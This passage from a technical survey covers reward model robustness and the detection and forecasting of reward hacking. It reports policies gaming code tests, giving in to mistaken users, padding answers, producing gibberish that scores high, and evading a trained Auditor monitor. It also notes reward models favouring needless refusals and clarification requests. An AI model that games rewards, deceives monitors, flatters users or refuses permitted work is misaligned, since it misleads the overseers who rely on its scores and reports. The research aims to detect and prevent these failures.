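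This kind of edit helps classifiers more than reward models. In the rewritten film reviews, any weight on the word "horror" increased the classifier's loss, whereas anything two answers share cancels out of a reward model's loss. Real neural networks don't store correctness and style in separate weights, so training on one may also change the other. But training only on same-style pairs can't directly remove a style bias.

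### Crome

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined minimal pairs with ties in a method called Crome. They started from UltraFeedback and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash which qualities, such as factual accuracy or relevance, should decide between answers to each question. Gemini then rewrote answers one quality at a time, with instructions to change as little else as possible. They paired each rewrite with its original, as the better answer if Gemini had improved a weak answer and as the worse one if it had damaged a good answer.

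The researchers made ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question. If both answers explain photosynthesis and the question is about tax returns, neither is useful, so a reward model that still scores the longer one higher is biased. With this method, the researchers didn't have to list the biases in advance.

Next came a filter. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original data, scored the new pairs, and the researchers kept those that it ranked wrongly or was unsure about. This is hard-negative mining in all but name. They then trained the final model on the old and new pairs together. Ordinary and edited pairs used the Bradley-Terry loss, and ties used

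−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest when the scores are equal (0.69) and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models that are built on Gemma 2 9B and output a score. RRM is an earlier method that adds training pairs with answers taken from other prompts.

| Test | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
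|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat pairs only | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset fell slightly while accuracy on edited text rose by eight points, so testing only on the held-out pairs would have missed the improvement. However, RRM, which uses no minimal pairs, did better than Crome on the difficult chat pairs.

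Much of Crome's improvement came from the ties. Every version with some kind of tie beat the version trained on quality edits alone. With ties on unrelated questions, a reward model could learn to ignore style only when an answer is off topic. That may be why the best results on reWordBench came from a different kind of tie, in which both answers were on topic. The language model made these ties by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse one's style.

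Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N selection among answers from Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4 compared Crome's selections with the standard model's. A separate test measured how often the selected answer complied with a harmful request.

| N | Crome's answer wins | Standard model's answer wins | Crome's share, ties excluded | Harmful compliance, standard | Harmful compliance, Crome |
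|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | – | 32.8% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 67.0% | 36.1% | 34.6% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 66.6% | 38.5% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 66.0% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 67.2% | 42.1% | 39.4% |

Crome's answers were better at every N, winning about two-thirds of the comparisons that were not ties, but its advantage did not grow with stronger optimisation. Its lead in wins across all comparisons rose from 14 points to 23 because ties became rarer as N grew. This was probably because the two reward models less often chose the same or equally good answers.

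The safety figures come closer to measuring exploitation, because they show harm rising as selection on the score gets stronger. From N = 2 to N = 32, harmful compliance rose by 9.4 points with the standard model and 7.2 with Crome, so training on edits removed about a quarter of the increase. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, so some of the increase may reflect a general preference for compliance.

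### Equal scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained on content-preserving edits instead, as the remedy for the failures they had found with reWordBench. They took HelpSteer2, a dataset of answers with human ratings, and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every answer. If s is the human rating, y the answer and y′ its paraphrase, the loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. The researchers set α to 10.

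| RewardBench category | Original pairs, standard | Original pairs, regularised | Edited pairs, standard | Edited pairs, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the drop in accuracy from original to edited pairs shrank by about half on difficult chat, from 16.6 points to 8.7. Slightly more than half of that change comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest from higher accuracy on the edited ones. On safety, accuracy fell on both the original and the edited pairs.

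The benefit extended to edits the model had never seen in training. In reasoning, the average drop from edits other than paraphrases shrank from 21.9 points to 16.6, although the drop from paraphrases grew slightly.

The regularised model led to better answers than the standard one, both under best-of-64 and after fine-tuning a policy on the best-of-64 answers, with win rates of up to 59%. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which also wrote the paraphrases. These comparisons measure final quality at a single N, so they can't show whether the regularised model delays or reduces a decline in quality as N grows.

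### Giving some training pairs less weight

Two methods from 2026 keep the original comparisons and change how much each one counts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduce the weight of any pair that the reward model seems to rank by its surface. Fixed rules remove features such as formatting or stock phrases from the preferred answer. If the answer's lead over the rejected one is m before an edit and m′ after it, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

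sensitivity = average of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits that make m′ negative)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where μ sets the extra penalty for a reversed ranking. If removing the headings cuts a lead from 1.5 to 1.2, the pair keeps a weight of 0.7. If the lead turns negative, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

The sensitivities have to be updated during training because an untrained reward model hasn't yet picked up the biases that the edits are meant to expose. With a 4-billion-parameter model, standard training gave a Hard accuracy of 41.3% on RM-Bench. Recalculating the weights throughout training raised it to 50.0%, but calculating them only once, before training, lowered it to 38.5%.

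Normal accuracy also rose, from 74.4% to 78.2%, and Easy accuracy hardly changed, so the model did more than switch to preferring plain answers. But about half of the improvement in the overall RM-Bench score came from the safety domain, where the pairs are least alike. The score on code, where a single error can make an answer wrong, improved by only 0.8 points.

*Patterning in Practice* takes the benchmark itself as the target. Its authors trained a reward model, then sampled many slightly different versions of its weights. If versions with a low loss on one training pair also tend to have a low loss on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, giving that training pair more weight should reduce the Hard loss. The measure of this effect is called a *susceptibility*:

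susceptibility = −Cov(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average loss)

The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 74,508 training pairs, solved for the weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses, and retrained with those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5. On chat, Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, Normal rose from 73.2% to 74.3% and Hard rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. These chat results show that the model's preference for elaborate answers (b in the invented formula) had almost vanished, but that it was hardly better at telling right from wrong (a).

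Removing the length bonus could still make the reward model much harder to exploit, since a policy could no longer use it to raise its score. But Easy accuracy fell by 44 points on harmless prompts that look alarming, so the model often preferred a refusal to a helpful reply. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had treated these pairs as teaching the model to favour length, and had reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring the pairs to normal weight cut the drop to 13 points without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

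Setting separate goals for each domain avoided most of that damage and raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points, but it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. The researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to test the outcome, so the gain is weaker evidence of improvement on unfamiliar pairs than a similar gain from another method would be. Neither *DynaCF* nor *Patterning in Practice* includes a best-of-N test or a policy trained with RL in its main results.

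### Retraining on a reward model's own failures

An editor that doesn't use the reward model may produce mistakes that the model already catches. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to search for answers it scores wrongly. To find bad answers that score well, they train a policy on reversed preferences, so it tends to write bad answers. At each step they choose, from its most probable next tokens, the one that raises the reward model's score most, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find good answers that score badly, they use an ordinary policy and choose tokens that lower the score.

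They applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, kept the new answers that reversed the ranking, and retrained on the enlarged dataset. On two safety datasets, the new models were more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so both drops are within the margin of error.

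Under best-of-16, PPO and DPO, policies optimised against the retrained model were about as harmless as those optimised against the original, or slightly more so. These results again measure the quality of the final policy, and the researchers stopped PPO early, which would hide any later decline. Exploitation depends on bad answers with high scores, which simpler edits also found, whereas the search's clearest advantage was in finding good answers with low scores.

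*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) looks directly for the more dangerous kind by training a policy with reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores high and a second reward model scores very low. These answers are deliberately unlike the training data, so they are far from minimal edits.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retraining a reward model on known exploits stops policies from exploiting it. The reward model, trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, scored replies to patients in counselling conversations. As a policy trained against it, the policy's reward kept rising, but its score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health support, peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37. A language model examined the policy's replies and listed the habits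 the reward model seemed to encourage.

The researchers then built about 15,000 new pairs, each of which matched a high-scoring reply that showed none of these habits with a reply to the same prompt that showed at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 pairs and retrained the reward model. Its test accuracy rose from 78.48% to 78.61%. A new policy still exploited it in the same way, and MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the habits this policy developed were new.

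These were whole replies from a policy, not near-identical edits, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from minimal pairs. The new pairs may also have preserved some of the old faults, since each preferred reply had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. But the experiment is still a reason to be wary of any fixed list of corrections, because the policy could switch to exploiting faults the list didn't cover.

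### Updating the reward model as the policy learns

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating the reward model while the policy trains, using wrong answers that are close to minimal edits of correct ones. At each step of GRPO training on maths problems, a rule-based checker finds a correct answer among the policy's samples. A second language model rewrites it to reach a wrong result, and the checker checks that the new answer is wrong. The reward model then takes a gradient step on the pair, using a Bradley-Terry loss. It also sees a reference answer for each problem, which makes its task easier than that of most reward models.

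The table gives the average share of correct answers on five maths tests.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B policy | Llama 3.2 1B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated with edited answers | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

(The paper gives 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the five scores in that row average 29.2%.)

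With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120 while its correctness collapsed, a clear sign of exploitation. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and correctness kept improving. Yet the two reward models were almost equally accurate on VerifyBench, which tests how well a model judges whether answers are correct. The fixed model scored 89.4% and the updated one stayed close to 89.7% throughout training, so ordinary accuracy could not have shown which one the policy would exploit.

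This is the strongest evidence that training on near-identical wrong answers can prevent exploitation, but it doesn't show that the similarity mattered. Hong and colleagues compared regular updates with no updates at all. Updates using the policy's own wrong answers might have worked equally well, because the reward model would still have changed before the policy could learn to exploit any one fault. The checker alone also did almost as well as Cooper, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would help where no such checker exists.

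### Gains in accuracy and gains under optimisation

The table gives changes in percentage points relative to standard training, unless it says otherwise.

| Method | Minimal-pair accuracy | Preference accuracy | Policy or best-of-N result | Exploitation tracked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crome | Missing (reWordBench +8.3) | UltraFeedback −0.6, RewardBench +6.3 | Best-of-32: 44.8% wins, 21.9% losses | Partly, through safety as N grows |
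| Equal scores for paraphrases | Missing (reWordBench +2.2) | RewardBench −3.7 | Best-of-64: up to 59% wins | No |
| DynaCF, 4B model | Normal +3.8, Hard +8.7 | RewardBench 2 +2.6 | Missing | No |
| DynaCF, 8B model | Normal +1.4, Hard +4.6 | RewardBench 2 +0.1 | Missing | No |
| Susceptibility weights, simple target | Normal −1.5, Hard +14.2 | RewardBench 2 −1.4 | Missing | No |
| Susceptibility weights, finer target | Normal +0.6, Hard +10.2 | RewardBench 2 −4.3 | Missing | No |
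| Retraining on self-discovered failures | Missing | −0.6 and −1.7 | Harmlessness equal or slightly better | No |
| Retraining on a policy's exploits | Missing | +0.1 | Quality rises, then falls | Yes |
| Cooper | Missing | Almost unchanged (VerifyBench) | 58.0% correct, against 29.2% with a fixed model | Yes |

The methods that raised RM-Bench scores were not tested by optimising a policy against the resulting reward models, and the experiments that tracked exploitation did not measure minimal-pair accuracy. The claim that training on near-identical wrong answers makes a reward model harder to exploit is therefore still untested. A proper test would train two reward models on the same number of extra pairs, near-identical for one and ordinary for the other, and then compare how much true reward a policy loses when optimised against each.

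Until someone runs that test, Crome and Cooper make a protective effect plausible, and Baldo and colleagues' result suggests one round of corrections may not be enough. Ordinary accuracy barely changed in both experiments that tracked exploitation, but one reward model remained exploitable and the other did not.

### Mislabelled edits, lost accuracy and the editor's style

A language model asked to damage an answer sometimes leaves it correct, and the pair then teaches the reward model to prefer one of two good answers. Hard-negative mining can increase the share of these bad labels. Suppose 5% of edited pairs have the wrong label, and a baseline reward model judges 80% of all pairs correctly. If we keep only the pairs where the baseline disagrees with the label, we keep 23% of the original set, made up of 19% where the baseline is wrong and 4% where the label is wrong. The share of bad labels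 has risen from 5% to 17%. With a baseline that is right 95% of the time, it would be 50%. As reward models improve, more of the pairs kept by a filter like this will therefore be labelling errors rather than hard negatives. Crome's filter also keeps pairs that the baseline is unsure about, which should reduce the effect.

Cooper uses an automatic checker to confirm that rewritten answers are wrong, but this check is less reliable than it seems. Hong and colleagues chose the checker because 96% of the answers it accepts are correct. However, it also rejects 37% of correct answers, usually because it can't parse their format. Cooper treats a rejection as confirmation, so a rewrite that is still correct has a fair chance of being labeled wrong.

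Drops in accuracy on ordinary pairs are harder to interpret. Most are small, and some may come from removing a bias that the test labels share. That explanation doesn't fit *Patterning in Practice*, where the reward model became worse at handling refusals, which users would notice.

The editing model's style can become a shortcut. In Cooper, every right answer comes from the policy and every wrong one from the rewriting model, so the reward model could lower its loss by recognising rewritten text. Hong and colleagues used the same language model as policy and rewriter, which reduces the difference in style at first, but the policy's style may drift as it trains. Crome is better protected because its rewrites are the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others. But if the filter left rewrites as the worse answer in 70% of pairs, a reward model that always scored Gemini's rewrites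 lower would rank 70% of pairs correctly.

The choice of editor matters. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, the gain on reWordBench for reward models that compare two answers directly fell from 12.7 points to 7.9. The drop could come from less accurate edits, a different style, or both. Researchers could separate the two by having the editor also rewrite the right answer without changing its content, so that both answers in each pair have the same style.

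## What do policies exploit that near-identical pairs do not contain?

Minimal pairs test the reward model's errors close to good answers, but optimisation can move the policy away from those answers. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of answers that the reward model's training data barely covered. The score then depends mostly on surface features that usually accompany quality.

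Small edits to an answer can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 300-token answer has about 38 million neighbours that differ in one token, out of roughly 10^1532 possible texts of that length. Nearly all of those texts are nonsense, which does no harm as long as the reward model scores them low. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found nonsense that scores high. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave random text an average score of −3.4 and GPT-5's answers 17.5, but it scored gibberish found by optimisation above 33. The same reward model ranks 95% of RM-Bench's same-style pairs correctly. The gibberish came from a deliberate attack with no KL penalty, so ordinary training might never reach it.

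A policy can also change a great deal without finding anything to exploit. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct, and checked all 25,600 answers in each run against the answer key. The average reward never exceeded the share of answers that were correct, though the runs were fairly short. The judge's estimates were off by about 0.07 on average, half the error of an ordinary judge built on the same language model.

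### A policy that wrote only exclamation marks

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of reward model for questions about images and videos. One scores each answer separately, as most reward models do. The other reads all the candidate answers together before scoring them. The researchers used both with GRPO to train Molmo2-4B, a small model that handles images and text.

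Training against the joint reward model raised the policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended answers, from 54.6% to 60.2%. Two of the four settings tried with separate scoring went badly wrong.

| Weights trained | Learning rate | KL penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small add-on (rank 32) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Stable, WildVision win rate 55.8% |
| Larger add-on (rank 64) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Repeated exclamation marks for every input |
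| Full model | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | Hallucination rate rose from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Full model | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | Hallucination rate 38.5%, WildVision win rate 53.4% |

In the second run, accuracy on a standard test of questions about images fell from 86.7% to about zero. A set of near-identical pairs contains no answers made of exclamation marks, so a reward model's accuracy on it doesn't measure how the model would score such answers.

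Ordinary accuracy did give some warning, however. Across six benchmarks, the reward model that scored answers separately averaged 54.0% and the one that scored them jointly averaged 64.8%, while guessing would give about 42%. These figures are for versions trained on a 73,000-example subset of the data, and different versions may have guided the policies.

Yang and colleagues call both failures reward hacking, but they don't report the scores that the exclamation marks received. The policy that wrote them may instead have stopped learning, because GRPO compares each score with its group's mean and provides no signal when every answer in a group gets the same score. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a run in which this happened after every answer had broken the required format and received the minimum reward of −2. The policy kept writing garbled text because it had no signal to help it recover. Its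 score stayed at the minimum, whereas exploitation would have raised it. Yang and colleagues' other policy, which hallucinated more, looks closer to ordinary exploitation, though its scores are missing too.

### Beam's early peak and collapse

Exploitation can also happen while the answers still look normal. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters and publicly available weights. In the part of training meant to make Beam more helpful in open-ended conversation, a reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer on nine qualities, such as correctness, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts.

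Reflection tracked quality with a separate judge, which it had adjusted to agree with human raters. It had this judge compare the policy with six other models on 455 prompts and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Under the first training recipe, the ratings peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. For the second recipe, Reflection strengthened the judges and reference answers, and the ratings levelled off early. For the third, it fixed the exploits it had found, and the ratings rose throughout training. The judge predicted that the final model would beat GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred the final model 56.3% of the time.

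Reflection had to suppress habits such as needless follow-up questions, self-praise, requests for clarification in place of an answer, and unwarranted refusals. The reward model also favoured longer answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length. In separate training on factual questions, the policy learned to exploit a judge that inferred confidence from wording, and Reflection replaced that judge's five-level reward with a three-level one.

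As with style, any bonus for these habits cancels out when both answers in a pair share them. A crossed pair could expose the bonus, but only if the test's designer thought to give the worse answer a follow-up question or some self-praise.

Human standards also shifted during the project. People rating early, weak versions of Beam based their overall judgement mostly on how fully an answer covered the request, but focus became more important with later versions. The labels in a fixed preference test can therefore become outdated even if the policy finds nothing new to exploit. For this reason, Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks, and it considers fresh labels on the policy's own answers the only reliable way to detect that reward and human preference have diverged. Pairs with a checkable error are less vulnerable because a wrong sum is still wrong however good the policy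 becomes.

### One model searches for weaknesses and another detects them

Reflection found its exploits by observing training as it went wrong. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a model to find exploits before that happens. Their method has two stages, and the reward model stays frozen in both.

In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns through PPO to write answers that score high and avoid detection. A much smaller network, the Auditor, learns to tell genuine answers from exploits. It reads the reward model's activations, the numbers computed just before the final score, because genuine answers and exploits can have the same score.

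The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Its genuine examples are preferred answers from the human comparisons. Since some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good, the researchers select suspicious ones with the formula

suspicion = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures how closely the Hacker's answer and the preferred answer differ from the rejected one in the same direction inside the reward model. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 3. G is then 1, and if C is 0.2, the suspicion is 0.8. If the Hacker's answer still scored 3 but differed from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred one, the suspicion would be near zero.

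In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains with PPO on the reward

gated reward = score × A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ, set to 2 or 3, controls how harshly doubt cuts the reward. Genuine answers kept about 80% of their reward on average, while exploits kept 5% to 7%.

The researchers tested the method on three tasks with three language models. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The agreement and length columns come from separate tasks, and the last two columns come from the coding task.

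| Training | Gives in to a mistaken user | Answer length (tokens) | Games the code tests | Passes held-out code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model once on discovered failures helped, but less than the Auditor did, even though both learned from the Hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually find a way around a single repair, whereas the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during the second stage, so although it resisted a Hacker that was trying to evade it, a longer run might still expose its weaknesses.

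The evidence that true quality fell is mixed. Beigi and colleagues plot reward against true performance and describe the code policy as collapsing below its starting level under plain PPO. Yet the same kind of policy passed 37.1% of held-out tests after PPO, up from 31.6% before. The plot may use a different measure. The table clearly shows a large increase in cheating, but that is not quite the same as a loss of true reward.

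Another experiment used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model scored above 0.85. Its averages for the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.89. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's averages are close partly because only high scorers were chosen, but the other averages show that its activations held information that its score did not reflect. Exploits were also very common among high-scoring answers, where selection matters most: in the researchers' sample of code answers that scored above 0.85, 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine.

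### Do exploits carry over from one task to another?

Beigi and colleagues also trained Hackers and Auditors on one task and tested them on the others. A Hacker trained only on code gave in to mistaken users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% before training, although it was never rewarded for doing so. Training a Hacker to agree with users raised its rate of cheating on code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

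Detection carried over less evenly between tasks. When an Auditor trained on agreement was tested on length, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. When either the training task or the test task was code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. The same pattern appeared when Auditors guided training. An Auditor trained on agreement cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, nearly matching the 162 tokens reached with an Auditor trained on length. But it cut cheating on code only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code cut it to 19.6%.

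Length and agreement are both ways of pleasing a reader, so it makes sense that a reward model represents them similarly. A test for one may give some warning about the other. The weak results for code suggest that the same test would give little warning of a very different kind of exploit.

### Do fixed tests go stale?

In discussing tools that detect reward hacking, Wang and colleagues object to fixed collections of known exploits, and much of their reasoning applies to pairs too. Exploits range from padded answers to tampering with software tests, so a single collection can hardly represent them all. Once developers tune their defences to a published collection, a good result may show only that they have covered the old exploits. Wang and colleagues compare new exploits to "zero-day" flaws in software, which attackers can use before anyone has had time to fix them. They recommend training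 hacker models to keep producing new exploits, as the first stage of Adversarial Reward Auditing does.

Baldo and colleagues trained a policy against a repaired reward model, and it developed mostly new habits, which a fixed test can miss. A fixed test can also fail simply because its prompts differ from the ones used in training. Shang and colleagues measured reward model accuracy on both kinds of prompt. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse than accuracy on the training prompts at predicting which reward model would improve a policy most, and it correlated negatively with the improvement. They measured improvement as the gain in gold reward, not as resistance to exploitation.

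An incomplete test can still be useful. Wang and colleagues accept that checks for length or formatting help with known weaknesses. As an invented example, suppose 30% of the reward models a developer is considering are badly exploitable, and a test wrongly fails 10% of the others. The table shows the chance that a reward model is badly exploitable given its test result, depending on what share of the exploitable models the test catches.

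| Share of bad reward models the test catches | Exploitable, if it fails | Exploitable, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 16% |
| 20% | 46% | 28% |

In the first row, the test is a useful filter, although about one in six of the reward models that pass is still exploitable. In the second row, the test is out of date. A pass then barely changes the chance of exploitation from the initial 30%, but a failure is still a reason for suspicion.

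The real cases fit this picture fairly well. The reward model behind the exclamation marks had low accuracy, as did the three that Malik and colleagues deliberately made poor. The Skywork model had high accuracy but was still vulnerable to gibberish. Wang and colleagues' argument is therefore strong against using a fixed test to certify a reward model as safe, but much weaker against using one to reject bad candidates before an expensive training run. Even for rejecting candidates, the test will gradually become less informative if a developer trains reward models on the same kind of pairs.

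### Forecasting when exploitation begins

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts exploitation from the way a policy will be trained, whereas all the tests so far examine the reward model. Its policies learned to solve programming problems whose automatic tests had a known loophole, so a policy could earn full reward without a correct solution. The *onset* of hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the policy's answers exploit the loophole. The paper records 325 training runs with 33 recipes, where a recipe includes the starting policy, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

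The simulator doesn't model the policy's weights. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the policy's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of imaginary answers from those probabilities, then updates them with a rule learned from real runs:

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

Both α and β depend on the batch. α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, and β lets a hack on one problem make hacks on other problems more likely. Repeating these two steps hundreds of times simulates one possible course of the training run, and repeating the whole simulation gives a range of onset times.

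Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a policy with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast the results of eight recipes for a policy with 4 billion. They also gave the simulator samples taken from the larger policy before training, but no data from that policy's training runs. They compared the forecasts with real runs and with the alternative of running each recipe five times.

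| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Five real runs did worse because onset varies widely between repeats of the same recipe. One of the eight recipes has zero error under both methods, perhaps because hacking never reached the halfway mark before training ended. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. A rank correlation from eight recipes is also imprecise. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total and one large run took about 49, so SimHack saves computing time when a developer compares more than about three recipes.

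The loophole stayed the same in these comparisons, but hacking began at widely different times. Presenting easy problems first made it begin earlier, as did sampling more answers per problem. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a hack that appears in the sample. If 1% of a policy's answers to a problem are hacks, a group of 16 answers has a 15% chance of containing one, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. When the researchers used the simulator to choose four new problem orders, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

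In Yang and colleagues' four runs, policies trained with the same kind of reward model ended up stable, hallucinating or writing exclamation marks, depending on the settings. A test of the reward model alone, whether on minimal pairs or ordinary ones, cannot predict such differences.

SimHack can forecast an exploit only if researchers already know how to detect it and it appeared in the reference runs, so Wang and colleagues' objection to fixed lists applies here too. The rewards came from software tests with a loophole, and nobody has shown that the method works for learned reward models. Onset is the point when cheating becomes common, so it doesn't measure how much true reward the policy loses.

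### How common a habit is and how much it pays

A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach the onset sooner. An equation that Reflection used to forecast Beam's behaviour helps to explain why. If a share π of the policy's answers show some habit, its log-odds, log(π / (1 − π)), change at the rate

2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here g is the habit's average lead in reward over other answers to the same prompt, measured in standard deviations, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The habit spreads if g is positive and shrinks if it is negative. With the same constant g, a habit that starts in 1% of answers takes about eight times as long to reach half of them as one that starts in 10%. But the rarer habit gets there first if its g is ten times as large.

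Reflection measured π and g before reinforcement learning began and fitted κη to one finished run. A related equation for reward predicted gains in reward, rather than losses of true quality, across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The equation for habits also predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection used such predictions to suppress needless Markdown and overly templated answers.

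A pair in which only one answer shows the habit can help estimate g, but it cannot provide π, which depends on the policy, or κη, which depends on the recipe.

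## How should pairs be built and scored to forecast exploitation?

A forecast of exploitation has to reflect the answers that a particular policy writes, so the pairs are best built from that policy's own answers. A research team would sample answers to the prompts it plans to train on, keep the ones that a checker accepts, and make the smallest change that turns each one wrong. High-scoring answers are the most useful, since the work on tail excess suggests that errors near the top of the score range determine what heavy optimisation selects. Nobody has run the whole study, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

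### Editing the policy's own correct answers

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* has the clearest example of such edits. The researchers trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write answers that a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would attribute to itself. The score was the log probability that DeepSeek answered yes when asked whether it had written the text. DeepSeek was not a reward model trained on preferences, but the policy optimised against its score as it would against a reward model's.

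In each of four domains, the researchers took 100 correct answers that the policy had written during training and made a wrong version of each, using the fixed rule and checker described earlier. They then copied both versions and added a neutral label, such as "Candidate response", to the top of each copy. The label doesn't affect quality, so it serves as a control that shows how much an irrelevant change moves the score.

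| Domain | Usual edit | Drop caused by the error | Change caused by the label | Edited pairs ranked correctly | Natural answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | Change the final letter | 1.25 | 0.67 | 91.5% | 71.4% |
| School maths | Add 1 to the final number | 2.51 | 0.78 | 98.0% | 83.0% |
| Python programs | Flip one operator or constant | 2.81 | 0.60 | 95.0% | 78.1% |
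| Database queries | Change one part of the query | 4.28 | 0.57 | 100.0% | 89.5% |

The scores are natural logarithms, so a drop of 1.25 divides the probability by about 3.5, and a drop of 4.28 divides it by about 72. The error mattered more than the label in every domain. Dividing the error's effect by the label's effect estimates how many such labels a wrong answer would need to score as high as a right one, if the effects added up. This ratio is about 1.9 for common-sense questions and 7.6 for database queries. It is the a/b threshold from the invented reward model, estimated on real answers.

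The last column covers questions for which the policy's own unedited answers included both right and wrong ones, and shows how often the right ones had the higher average score. DeepSeek's score separated these answers much less reliably than the edited pairs, which is a reason to be cautious about accuracy on edited pairs. One likely reason for the gap is that the maths and common-sense edits changed only the final answer, so it contradicted the working above it. A reward model can detect that contradiction without being able to solve the problem.

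A better edit for maths might be to change a number halfway through the solution and let the policy write the rest. The mistake would carry through to the end, and the checker could confirm that the final answer was wrong. The two solutions would differ in more words, but the wrong one would look more like something the policy might write.

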